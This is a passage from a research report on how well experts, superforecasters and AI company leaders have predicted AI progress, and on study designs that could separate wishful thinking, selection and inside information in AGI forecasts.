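Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate. As individuals, both did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the existing trend. Specialist knowledge may have helped the experts with AI, but it didn't make them better forecasters overall.

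### LEAP forecasts that events overtook

LEAP's panel has also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

The result came almost five years early, but on a test set of only 15 problems. The experts' 14% amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. One reader of the institute's post pointed out that the previous leaders had solved one problem each, three different ones in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. The experts underestimated the score, but it may exaggerate how much the models had improved.

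The panel's forecasts for METR's time horizon are harder to dismiss. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, measures how long a software task can be, in a human expert's time, for AI to still succeed 80% of the time. In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what the longest horizon would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median and was only 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months left in the year.

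These misses slightly support the company leaders' forecasts. Leaders expected far more from AI than the LEAP panel did, and where outcomes have exceeded the panel's forecasts, part of that gap came from the panel forecasting too low. The comparison is weaker evidence about rank-and-file insiders, since the panel's experts include company staff and missed in the same direction as everyone else.

### Amodei and the 90%

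In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. Fortune (2025) took him to mean code produced anywhere. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* more charitably took him to mean code at Anthropic. These are the main figures published since then.

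| Date | Months after the prediction | Share written by AI | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 7 | About 50% of merged code at Anthropic | Redwood Research's estimate |
| January 2026 | 10 | 70–90% of code at Anthropic | A company spokesperson |
| January 2026 | 10 | About 29% of Python functions on GitHub in the US | A study in *Science* |
| May 2026 | 14 | More than 80% of merged code at Anthropic | Anthropic's internal data |

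Both January figures come from Fortune (2026), and the last from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Studies usually use data collected well before they are published, so the 29% figure was probably out of date when it appeared. Merged code is code that engineers have accepted into the company's shared software, so it leaves out scripts that someone runs once and throws away. Leaving them out makes a big difference. Redwood Research thinks a count of all useful code would have been closer to 90% than to 50% even in October.

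So the prediction failed on the most natural reading, in the direction that suited Amodei. But he was much closer than someone who expected little to change. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of its code before February 2025. Suppose an outsider had predicted 20% for September 2025 and the truth was 50%. Amodei's 90% would have been 40 points too high and the outsider's forecast 30 points too low, so the gap between them would reflect both his better knowledge and his exaggeration. Real outsiders did underestimate AI in this way. 80,000 Hours notes that published AI researchers surveyed in 2022 thought AI wouldn't be able to write simple Python code until around 2027.

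A single miss is also weak evidence of bias. Redwood Research suggests reading Amodei as about 65% confident that AI would reach 90% within six months. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who is 65% confident is wrong 35% of the time. Redwood Research estimates that its own forecast would have beaten his by a little over one bit, which means it would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the 35% probability that his did.

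His later statements are more revealing. In September 2025 he put the share at "70, 80, 90%". The next month he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when Benioff asked him to confirm the figure, he said it held on many teams but not uniformly. A chief executive can find out how much of his company's code AI writes, so a lack of information is a poor excuse. Strategic reporting and careless speech explain the overstatement about equally well, and both explain it better than desire does. However, Redwood Research's 50% figure relies partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees that nobody else can check.

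Not everyone scored the prediction as a failure. Daring Fireball had saved it for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that AI might well be writing 90% or more of the lines of code produced that day, though nobody had counted them. When a prediction is this loose, people can reach the verdict they prefer, so desire can bias the scoring as well as the forecast.

Other leaders' predictions are mixed. Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* graded as mostly false. Zuckerberg said in April 2025 that AI would do "maybe half" of the development on one Meta project within a year, according to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025). Outsiders can't score that prediction without Meta's internal records. People who collect predictions tend to remember bold failures,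 so a list of leaders' mistakes would look damning even if leaders were right fairly often.

### Worried forecasters who expected too much, and too little

AI 2027, the scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, is a useful comparison because its writers want AI to slow down. Its overall timeline was also close to a real forecast. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that it resembled Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

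*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a self-assessment, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the pace described in AI 2027. At that pace, a development expected after twelve months would take about eighteen.

| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults), mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
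| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI tools | Higher | Behind pace |

The writers chose a harsh method for grading their own work, although people who grade themselves can be lenient. They averaged over categories of prediction because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, and they didn't want those to dominate. The median over individual predictions would have been 84%. They also admitted an error in a graph of coding time horizons. Progress was slightly ahead of the trajectory their model implied, but only two-thirds as fast as the one they had drawn.

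The group wanted slow AI progress but forecast faster progress than occurred, so wishful thinking can't explain the error. A wish for attention could explain it. During 2025, however, the group moved its forecasts to later dates, even though that made its warnings less urgent, which suggests that it was following the evidence.

A larger group of worried forecasters did better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scored the forecasts of 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey around the start of 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

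| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
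| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

If these people wanted AI to progress slowly and the public to take notice, several of their errors are in the direction that wishful thinking would produce. They underestimated AI's hacking skill and revenue, and they overestimated public concern threefold. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of AI's usefulness for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did.

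But most of those errors have more ordinary explanations. Many respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores because such scores would attract scrutiny. The revenue question gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on data from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple. Tripling the correct figure still gives only $19.2 billion, well below the actual result, because revenue grew almost fivefold, which few people in any camp expected.

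Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, but chance could easily account for the difference.

### Developers who felt faster and were slower

Forecasts about one's own work should be the easiest to get right, and METR tested some in a randomised trial. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, with equal odds. The developers completed 246 tasks, mostly using Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet when AI was allowed.

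| Who estimated the effect of AI on working time | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 54 machine learning experts, beforehand | 38% less time |
| 34 economists, beforehand | 39% less time |
| The developers, beforehand | 24% less time |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% less time |
| Measured result | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) |

Everyone predicted the wrong direction. The developers knew the projects intimately and came closest, so their knowledge probably helped, but they were still off by 43 points. They could tell long tasks from short ones, as the times they predicted had a correlation of about 0.6 with the times they took, but they misjudged how AI would affect those times.

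The developers may have wanted AI to help, but several other things could have misled them. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time. They also accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and the time lost reviewing the rest may be hard to notice.

The outside forecasts are evidence against desire as the main cause. The machine learning group included staff from leading AI companies, who had a stake in AI being useful. The economists were mostly academics and doctoral students with less to gain, yet their average forecast was almost identical. Both groups could have read the same literature, including two earlier experiments which found that AI sped up coding by 56% and 21% on simpler or more artificial tasks. Those results average 38.5%, so an unbiased reader could have arrived at the experts' number, though the match may be a coincidence.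 The experts could earn up to $50 for accuracy ($100 for about a third of them), which gave them some reason to try.

Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings. The projects were large and old, and the developers knew them so well that AI had little to add. A beginner starting a new program might have gained a lot.

The result was also soon out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (between 38% less and 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (between 15% less and 9% more), according to METR (2026). Both ranges include no effect. METR calls this very weak evidence, because many developers now refused to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it.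 The experiment therefore missed the people and tasks that probably benefited most from AI, and METR thinks the true speed-up is larger.

The original developers' forecast of 24% is well within the range that METR measured for the returning group. The developers may have been wrong about early 2025 but roughly right about the end of the year. Amodei's prediction may also have failed because it was too early. Whether a forecaster looks biased or well informed on the direction-of-error test can therefore depend on when someone checks the forecast.

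The trial also changed other people's forecasts. The AI Futures Project explained that AI 2027 had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025 because the trial's results weren't out yet.

### What insiders see first

None of these scores directly measures private information. The most obvious kind is early access. When LEAP's panelists were forecasting METR's time horizon in late April, anyone who had already seen the Mythos result knew the answer would exceed three hours. Amodei made his prediction about code within weeks of Anthropic launching its programming tool, Claude Code, and had presumably watched his own engineers use it.

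Few reliable figures exist for the delay between a model's internal use and its release. A reader of the AI Futures Project's grading guessed that the delay was about a month for the best coding models, noting that Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 less than two and a half months apart. A short gap between releases limits how long a finished model can stay ahead of the public one, but it is weak evidence about unfinished models.

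Even without an exact figure, we can estimate how much a lead should shift insiders' forecasts. If insiders are three months ahead, they know today what outsiders will learn over the next three months, so their forecasts should differ from outsiders' by about as much as outsiders will revise theirs in that time. 80,000 Hours reports that Metaculus users' average forecast for AGI fell from 50 years away to five years away over four years. The predicted date therefore moved about 41 years earlier, or roughly two and a half years per quarter, so a three-month lead could have explained a fair-sized gap during that period. But in the year to February 2026 the predicted date moved two years later, so an insider with the same lead should have expected AGI half a year later than outsiders did.

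A lead of a few months therefore can't easily explain why some company leaders expect AGI decades earlier than the LEAP panel does. For inside knowledge to explain the gap, these leaders would need to know something that outsiders won't learn from the next few releases, such as a research result kept secret for years. That is possible, but it gets harder to believe each time a new model comes out and most outsiders keep their later dates.

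Companies also run evaluations that they don't publish in full. The AI Futures Project reports that Anthropic asked its technical staff how much AI sped up their coding, and the median answer was a factor of two. Staff who see such surveys know something that outsiders don't, but this evidence can mislead them, since developers in METR's study felt faster when they were slower. Sarma and colleagues add that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

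Prediction markets offer different evidence because people bet money on what they think they know. OpenAI confirmed that it fired an employee who had used its confidential information in connection with markets such as Polymarket, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the trades, so they could have concerned a release date, a personnel change or something more important.

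In May 2026, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using confidential company data to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket (Associated Press, *Google employee charged with using confidential search data*, WCBI, 2026). His lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the case (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026). The alleged bets were on which people would top Google's search rankings for 2025, not on AI progress.

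The OpenAI case confirms that at least one employee at a leading AI company used inside knowledge on these markets, but neither case shows that insiders know when AGI will arrive. Someone who has seen next month's launch plan has a large advantage on a question about next month, but the plan may not help them answer one about 2035.

### From short-term scores to AGI

How far leaders missed on earlier predictions may not show how far off their AGI dates are, because a forecaster could extend a trend well and still misjudge where it stops. Redwood Research read Amodei's prediction about AI-written code as a median of 4.5 months and expected it to take 9 to 15, or two to three times as long. Jack Clark's early-2027 date for "powerful AI" was about 16 months away when he confirmed it, so the same correction would move it to between mid-2028 and early 2030. But the share of code that AI writes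 was already rising fast in 2025, while powerful AI may depend on discoveries that nobody has made.

The available data support that caution. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy had no clear relationship with beliefs about long-term risk, and in Epoch AI's survey it hardly varied with beliefs about HLMI. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive if only one of them thinks the tests measure what matters.

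Timing can also make a whole group look better informed than it is. Between 2022 and mid-2025, AI test scores rose faster than most people expected, so anyone who always predicts rapid progress looked well informed. The same person looked too optimistic about SWE-bench in 2025, then well informed again when GPT-5.2 exceeded LEAP's forecast. Adding more questions from the same period helps less than it seems. If n questions have an average pairwise correlation of c, they carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent questions. Four AI benchmarks with a correlation of 0.7 therefore count as about 1.3 independent questions.

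Several of the tournament's longer-range questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but the more likely answer, no, would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to one, which is almost no evidence about who was better informed.

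Extinction forecasts are even harder to check. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to check them. Nearly all of the forecasters will be dead by 2100. If humanity survives until then, the AI experts who gave extinction a 3% chance will have assigned 97% to what happened, and the superforecasters 99.62%, which favours the superforecasters by only about 1.03 to one.

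## Which study designs could tell desire, selection and information apart?

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 until then, so researchers who want to know why stakeholders disagree about AGI need a method that doesn't depend on the outcome. Economists have developed several while studying bankers, share analysts and competitive debaters. Each isolates one possible cause of biased forecasts, and all would work on AI forecasters with some changes.

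### Random stakes

If a researcher randomly assigns who gains from an outcome, the two groups will on average start with the same beliefs and information. A systematic difference between their forecasts must then come from their stake in the outcome.

In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) ran this experiment with 145 Oxford students. Each student looked at 12 charts of past wheat prices and predicted the price on a later day, knowing it would be between £4,000 and £16,000. "Farmers" earned more if the price was high, while "bakers", who had to buy the wheat, earned more if it was low. In most sessions, each £1,000 of imaginary profit was worth £1 in real money, and everyone could earn a separate bonus for accuracy.

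The farmers' predictions were £452 higher than the bakers' (standard error £123), a gap of about 4% of the possible range, with at most £12 at stake. This excludes 13 students who admitted shading their answers. Including them reduces the gap to £390, which makes sense because a cautious farmer can insure himself by predicting a low price, so that he collects the accuracy bonus if his wheat sells badly.

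Mayraz's model of the bias is short. If a person's unbiased belief follows a bell curve, the wish moves its centre by

shift = ψκσ²,

where ψ is how prone the person is to optimism, κ is how much they gain for each unit of the outcome, and σ is the standard deviation of their unbiased belief. A rival theory holds that people trade the pleasure of hoping against the cost of being wrong. In that case the shift should also be divided by the reward for accuracy, and raising the top bonus from £1 to £5 should have cut the gap to a fifth. Instead the gap was £298 with the small bonus and £645 with the large one. Chance could explain the increase, but the data reject a fall to a fifth. Paying AI forecasters for accuracy may therefore do little to remove wishful thinking, although £5 is not much of a test.

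The gap was £635 on the six charts that students found most uncertain and £269 on the other six, which fits the model's prediction that bias grows with the variance of a forecaster's beliefs (σ²). People are far less certain about the date of AGI than about next year's test scores. If the formula holds elsewhere, doubling a forecaster's standard deviation quadruples the bias, so uncertainty should add more bias to forecasts of AGI than to forecasts of test scores.

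Mayraz assigned roles to 12 whole sessions rather than to 145 individual students, which weakens the result. The published margin of error treats students in the same session as independent. If a student's question to the experimenter influenced the whole room, the true margin would be larger.

For an AI version, a researcher could ask 400 forecasters how long a software task AI will be able to complete by the end of next year, as measured by METR. Half, chosen at random, would receive up to $200 for a high result, and the other half would receive the same for a low one. All would also earn a bonus for accuracy. Including AI company staff would be awkward, because anyone who had seen an unreleased model's score would be betting on confidential information.

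This experiment would show whether AI forecasters are prone to wishful thinking at all, but not how much of anyone's present AGI forecast comes from it. It could understate the bias in longer forecasts, because the question has to resolve within a year or two, when uncertainty is lower. $200 is also tiny compared with the value of the shares some forecasters own, or with the wish not to die.

### Random sides

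Many people who make forecasts about AI also argue about it for a living. A company's policy staff argue that its technology will transform the economy, and a campaigner argues that AI could kill everyone. Making the same case every day might change what they believe, even if they had no strong preference to begin with.

Debating competitions offer a way to test this, because the organisers assign debaters' sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, covering 19 motions. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare after learning their side. Just before speaking, they estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true. For example, on a motion regretting free movement within the EU, one statement concerned how many British people thought that Europe's passport-free area did their country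 more harm than good. Debaters also estimated how likely their side of the motion was to win most of the parallel debates in other rooms, and divided some money between two charities.

The two sides held the same factual beliefs at the start of the tournament. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters arguing for a motion rated statements that helped its case as 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did (standard error 1.1). They were also 5.9 points more confident in the case for the motion (standard error 1.0). The gap in donations was too small to distinguish from zero. Overall, the effects were about a fifth as large as those in comparable laboratory studies. At the two online competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues varied the prize for accuracy between €5 and €50 and found no clear evidence that the larger prize reduced either gap.

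After an hour of debate, the gap in factual beliefs had narrowed to about 5 points and the gap in confidence had widened to about 8. The debaters' disagreement came from a random draw, so a disagreement can outlast a debate without either side having better evidence or a deeper theory. This matters for interpreting the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, where the two camps also stayed far apart after weeks of argument.

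An AI version of the collaboration could assign participants to sides at random. Each participant would give a private forecast, spend a week writing the best case for or against AGI before 2035, and then forecast again. Selection couldn't explain a gap between the two sides' forecasts, because nobody would have chosen their side.

Information could still explain a difference between the two sides' forecasts, however. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters' bias arose partly because they came up with more arguments for their own side. Someone who has thought of six reasons to expect AGI soon and two reasons to doubt it may expect AGI soon without wanting it. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving everyone the same full list of arguments before the final forecast. The experiment would still measure the effect of advocacy rather than the effect of wanting AGI to arrive. A week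 also wouldn't show the effect of ten years of advocacy, which could build up or wear off as the novelty fades. More experienced debaters showed less bias about facts, but no less bias in their confidence.

### What people do with their own money

Private financial decisions can help distinguish sincere forecasts from sales talk. A person may tell investors something they don't believe, but they have little reason to deceive themselves when buying a house.

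*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) applied this idea to people who had packaged American mortgages into bonds before the crash of 2007–2009. Many critics assumed that these people knew house prices would collapse and kept selling the bonds anyway. If so, they should have sold their own spare homes, or at least stopped buying. The researchers drew 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference, traced their homes through public records, and compared the managers with 400 share analysts who didn't cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property.

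| Group | Second homes bought, or moves to a more expensive home, per homeowner in 2005 |
|---|---|
| Securitisation managers | 0.121 |
| Share analysts | 0.070 |
| Lawyers | 0.082 |

The managers bought *more* housing near the peak. After adjustment for age and for who already owned several homes, they made about 0.07 more purchases per homeowner than the analysts, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Their lead over the lawyers was smaller and could be due to chance. Of the three boom years, 2005 had the largest gap with the analysts, but when the data are pooled into two-year periods, the managers bought more in every period from 2002 to 2007. They were also no quicker to sell before the crash, and their homes did worse as investments than those of either comparison group.

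Most of the managers probably believed what they were selling, but the study can't show why. Working in the business may have made them hopeful about house prices, or hopeful people may have chosen the business. Cheng and colleagues also couldn't see the managers' other investments. Large bonuses may have paid for some of the managers' houses. To reduce this problem, the researchers compared the managers with analysts at similar firms, whose incomes also rose.

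For AI staff, the nearest equivalent is saving for retirement. Someone who expects either great abundance or human extinction within ten years has less reason to save for old age, as Chow and colleagues argued about interest rates. Researchers could compare the pension contributions of AI company staff with those of software engineers of the same age and income elsewhere. If staff who predict AGI by 2030 save as much as those engineers, they may not fully believe their predictions.

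They may also be saving to collect an employer match. If an employer matches savings dollar for dollar, an employee still breaks even on average when there is a 50% chance that the money will never matter to them, ignoring tax and investment returns. Contributions above the matched amount would be more informative, but even those could be a sensible precaution against being wrong about AGI.

Sales of company shares are hard to interpret because they depend on more than what people expect. A person with $40 million in one company has good reason to sell some of it, even if they expect the price to double, because losing everything would hurt more than another $40 million would help. Cheng and colleagues preferred to study homes rather than employers' shares because loyalty to an employer also affects whether people sell. The most useful study would compare share sales by coworkers who have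 similar wealth and tax bills but forecast different dates for AGI.

Conduct can also make people seem more optimistic than they are. Seybert (2009), in *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets*, notes that earlier research gave only weak evidence that people overestimate the chance of events they want, but strong evidence that they bet more heavily on them. An engineer who keeps all her shares may want her company to succeed without expecting it to. In Seybert's two experiments, other traders took heavy bets on desired events as a sign of favourable information and became more optimistic themselves. Outsiders who treat insiders' investments as a signal about AGI could make the same mistake.

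### One forecaster, two audiences

Strategic reporting should change with the audience, while sincere belief shouldn't. In the earlier formula for a reported forecast, R = B + bW + S, only S depends on the audience. When the same person answers the same question in public and in private, the underlying belief B and the effect of the wish bW therefore cancel:

R(public) − R(private) = S(public) − S(private).

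If the private answer is honest, S(private) is zero and the difference between the public and private answers measures strategic reporting. For example, if a chief executive tells reporters that AGI will arrive in 2028 but honestly answers 2031 in an anonymous survey, strategic reporting accounts for the three-year difference.

*Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2009) uses a version of this test that needs no private answers. Share analysts publish recommendations, such as "buy" or "sell", and forecast each company's earnings. Small investors tend to take the recommendations at face value, while large investors discount them. Company managers like favorable recommendations but prefer low earnings forecasts, which the company can then beat. An analyst who is sincerely optimistic about a company should therefore be generous in both, while one who wants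 to please its managers should combine a favorable recommendation with a low earnings forecast.

The draft covers about 2,500 companies from 1994 to 2002. Some analysts were "affiliated", meaning their own bank had helped the company sell its shares. Affiliated analysts gave more positive recommendations than other analysts but lower earnings forecasts, and those with the most positive recommendations made the most negative forecasts. Sincere enthusiasm can't easily explain that pattern. Among unaffiliated analysts the relationship was slightly positive and not statistically significant, yet the draft classes between 44% and 76% of them as strong strategic distorters, depending on the measure. That wide range suggests the method is better at detecting strategic distortion than at counting the analysts who engage in it. The published version, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014), also found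 that strategic distortion was common and rose with signs of conflicting incentives.

*Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) cites research showing that analysts issue overly positive recommendations to the public while privately giving useful information to a small circle of fund managers.

AI researchers could compare public and private forecasts directly. The organisers of LEAP already hold private forecasts from people at leading AI companies. With the forecasters' consent, researchers could collect their press interviews, podcasts and posts, and have readers who don't know the private answers turn each statement into a date or a probability. This would also test Coxon's claim that senior staff sound calmer in public than they do among themselves. If he is right, their public risk forecasts should be lower than their private ones.

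Many public statements would be too vague to use, and the people who give interviews may not be typical of their colleagues. A respondent who doubts that a survey is anonymous may also repeat their public line, so the two answers would match even if neither was honest. Malmendier and Shanthikumar's test has a similar limit, because an analyst's real opinion of a company can hide a strategic distortion. Finding no gap between the two answers is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, although a gap is good evidence of strategic reporting.

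The design also can't distinguish desire from selection or information. All three affect what a person believes, so they influence the public and private answers equally and cancel out.

### The same person before and after a new job

Following the same people from one job to another removes much of the effect of selection. Suppose that

forecast = personal baseline + effect of stake + effect of information + error.

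The baseline is everything lasting about a person that influences their forecast, such as temperament, training and whatever first drew them to AI. If the baseline stays the same, subtracting a person's old forecast from their new one removes it.

Two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, each give a probability of AGI by 2035. Ana's baseline is 40% and Ben's is 15%. Working at an AI company adds 6 percentage points through the stake and 4 through inside information. Between two surveys, Ana moves from a university to an AI company and Ben moves from an AI company to a university. For simplicity, there is no error, and Ben's inside information is out of date by the second survey.

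| | First survey | Second survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% (university) | 50% (company) | +10 |
| Ben | 25% (company) | 15% (university) | −10 |

The company employee was 15 points less confident of early AGI than the academic in the first survey, and 35 points more confident in the second. A researcher who used either survey alone would misjudge the job's effect, because Ana and Ben differed to begin with. The change in each person's confidence between the surveys gives the correct effect of 10 points.

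News about AI complicates this only a little. If a new model raised everyone's forecast by 5 points between the surveys, Ana's forecast would rise by 15 points and Ben's would fall by 5. Half the difference between those changes is still 10 points. Researchers could also estimate the effect of news by measuring how forecasts changed among people who stayed in the same job.

A changing baseline is a bigger problem. Ana may have applied to the company because a paper had just convinced her that AGI was near. If the paper raised her baseline by 8 points after the first survey, her forecast would rise by 18 points, and the researcher would wrongly attribute all 18 to the job. Frequent surveys would help because they could show whether her forecast rose before she applied or after she started.

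LEAP is well suited to studying whether people's forecasts change when they change employers, because its monthly surveys go to many of the same experts, some of whom have probably changed jobs. Murphy and colleagues compared professions, which doesn't show whether a person's forecasts change after a move. The Forecasting Research Institute could test this by asking panelists for their job history and matching it to the forecasts it already has.

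Lehmer, Lourie and Shanthikumar (2019) used job changes in a similar way to study share analysts in *Broker Trading Volume*. They found that analysts with more optimistic earnings forecasts generated more trading for their brokerage firms. When analysts changed firms, the trading volume followed them, which suggests that the analysts, not the firms, were responsible for it. If AI forecasters still predicted early dates after leaving a company, that would point to selection or lasting knowledge. If they shifted to later dates soon after giving up their stake, the stake would be a better explanation.

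A researcher can also remove the baseline without waiting for anyone to change jobs, by having each person forecast several companies at once. *Forecasting in a Polarized World* found that American share analysts forecast earnings roughly 9% to 10% lower when their politics differed from the chief executive's. Sorting couldn't explain the results, because Democratic and Republican analysts covered similar sets of companies. A survey could similarly ask staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the test scores of all three companies' next models. A general belief in fast progress would raise all three forecasts, while a stake in one company should mostly raise the forecast for that company. Inside knowledge would also affect the forecast for the employer, but unlike a wish, it should make that forecast more accurate.

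### Separating the stake from the information

We can't tell how much of Ana's 10 points came from wanting her company to succeed and how much from seeing its models, because her new job gave her shares and access at about the same time. To separate the two effects, researchers need cases where someone's shares change but their access doesn't, or the reverse.

An unexpected grant of shares would be a better test than a vesting date of whether a financial stake changes someone's forecast. People learn nothing new about AI on the day their shares vest, so better information couldn't explain a jump in their forecasts, but their stake may barely change that day. Someone who is 95% sure of staying until the shares vest already expects to own 95% of them, so vesting adds only the last 5%. An unexpected grant would avoid this problem, but the company must not have awarded it for work that also taught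 the person something about AI.

Differences in equity between colleagues may be more useful still. Imagine two engineers on the same team who use the same unreleased models. One joined early and has shares worth $20 million, while the other joined late and has shares worth $1 million. The share price doubles after a successful release. Both learn the same things from the release, but the first gains $20 million and the second $1 million. If the first engineer's probability of early AGI rises by 8 points and the second's by 5, the extra 3 points could be the effect of the stake. (They could also come from temperament, since early hires may react more strongly to good news about a company they joined when few others believed in it.)

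A company could use a lottery to tell desire, selection and information apart better than any outside researcher could. When staff want to sell more shares than the rules allow, the company could draw names to decide who sells first. Winners who sold would have a smaller stake than the losers but the same information, and nobody would have chosen their group. Researchers would need to compare the forecasts of everyone who won with those of everyone who lost, including winners who kept their shares.

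Outside safety testers may see a model before its release but own no shares in the company. Former employees may be in the opposite position, with many shares and no access. If testers' forecasts rise when they get access, information is the likely cause. But this comparison removes only the financial interest in the company, because testers still have a stake in their own work, which dangerous models make more important.

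### How many people a study would need

Small surveys can miss even a fairly important link between wishes and forecasts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

n = 3 + [(1.96 + 0.84)/z]², where z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)].

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For a correlation of 0.2, z is 0.203 and n is 194 people. Solving the formula for the correlation, using the sample sizes of past surveys, gives the smallest correlation those surveys could reliably have detected if every respondent had answered both questions.

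| Group | People | Smallest correlation detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts at five leading AI companies | 20 | 0.59 |
| Industry professionals in Karger and colleagues' final sample | 27 | 0.52 |
| Respondents to Bensinger's survey of people working on AI risk | 44 | 0.41 |
| All LEAP industry experts in the first three surveys | 76 | 0.32 |
| All of Field's respondents | 111 | 0.26 |
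| All LEAP experts | 339 | 0.15 |
| AI Digest's forecasters | 421 | 0.14 |
| Published researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey | 2,778 | 0.05 |

The groups with the largest financial stakes are the smallest. The larger samples could detect a modest correlation between the date people want and the date they expect, but they would be less useful for studying how equity relates to forecasts if only a few dozen respondents owned a meaningful amount of it.

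Imprecise questions raise the number of respondents a study needs. If a survey's measure of desire has a reliability of 0.6 and its forecast question a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.2 will appear as 0.2 × √(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.14. Detecting the smaller correlation takes roughly 400 people instead of 194.

Following people through job changes requires fewer participants, but they are harder to find. Suppose the changes in people's forecasts between surveys normally have a standard deviation of 12 points, and a new job changes forecasts by 3 points on average. A study would need about 126 people who changed jobs to detect that change. If one panelist in ten moved between a university and a company each year, LEAP's 339 experts would provide only about 34 a year, enough to detect an average change of about 6 points. The institute could pool several years of moves, or recruit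 doctoral students shortly before they take their first jobs.

### Questions to add

An existing survey could start collecting the missing data with five additional questions.

- When would you like AGI to arrive, if ever? The survey should use the same definition as in its forecast question. It could then ask for the preferred date if AGI were certain to be safe, which would show how much of a wish for delay comes from fear.
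- How much of your household's wealth depends on the value of AI companies? Broad bands would protect privacy, and the answer should include shares that haven't vested.
- Who pays your salary or funds your research? A university researcher with a grant from an AI company and one with a grant from a safety funder have different stakes, although most surveys would call both of them academics.
- In the past three months, have you used an AI model, or seen test results, that the public couldn't? A yes or no is enough, and respondents wouldn't have to reveal anything confidential.
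- Before you first worked on AI, when did you expect AGI to arrive, and how dangerous did you think it would be?

The order of the questions could affect the answers. Someone who has just named 2060 as their ideal date may adjust their forecast to look consistent, or to look unbiased. Researchers should therefore ask for the forecast first, or randomise the order and check whether it matters.

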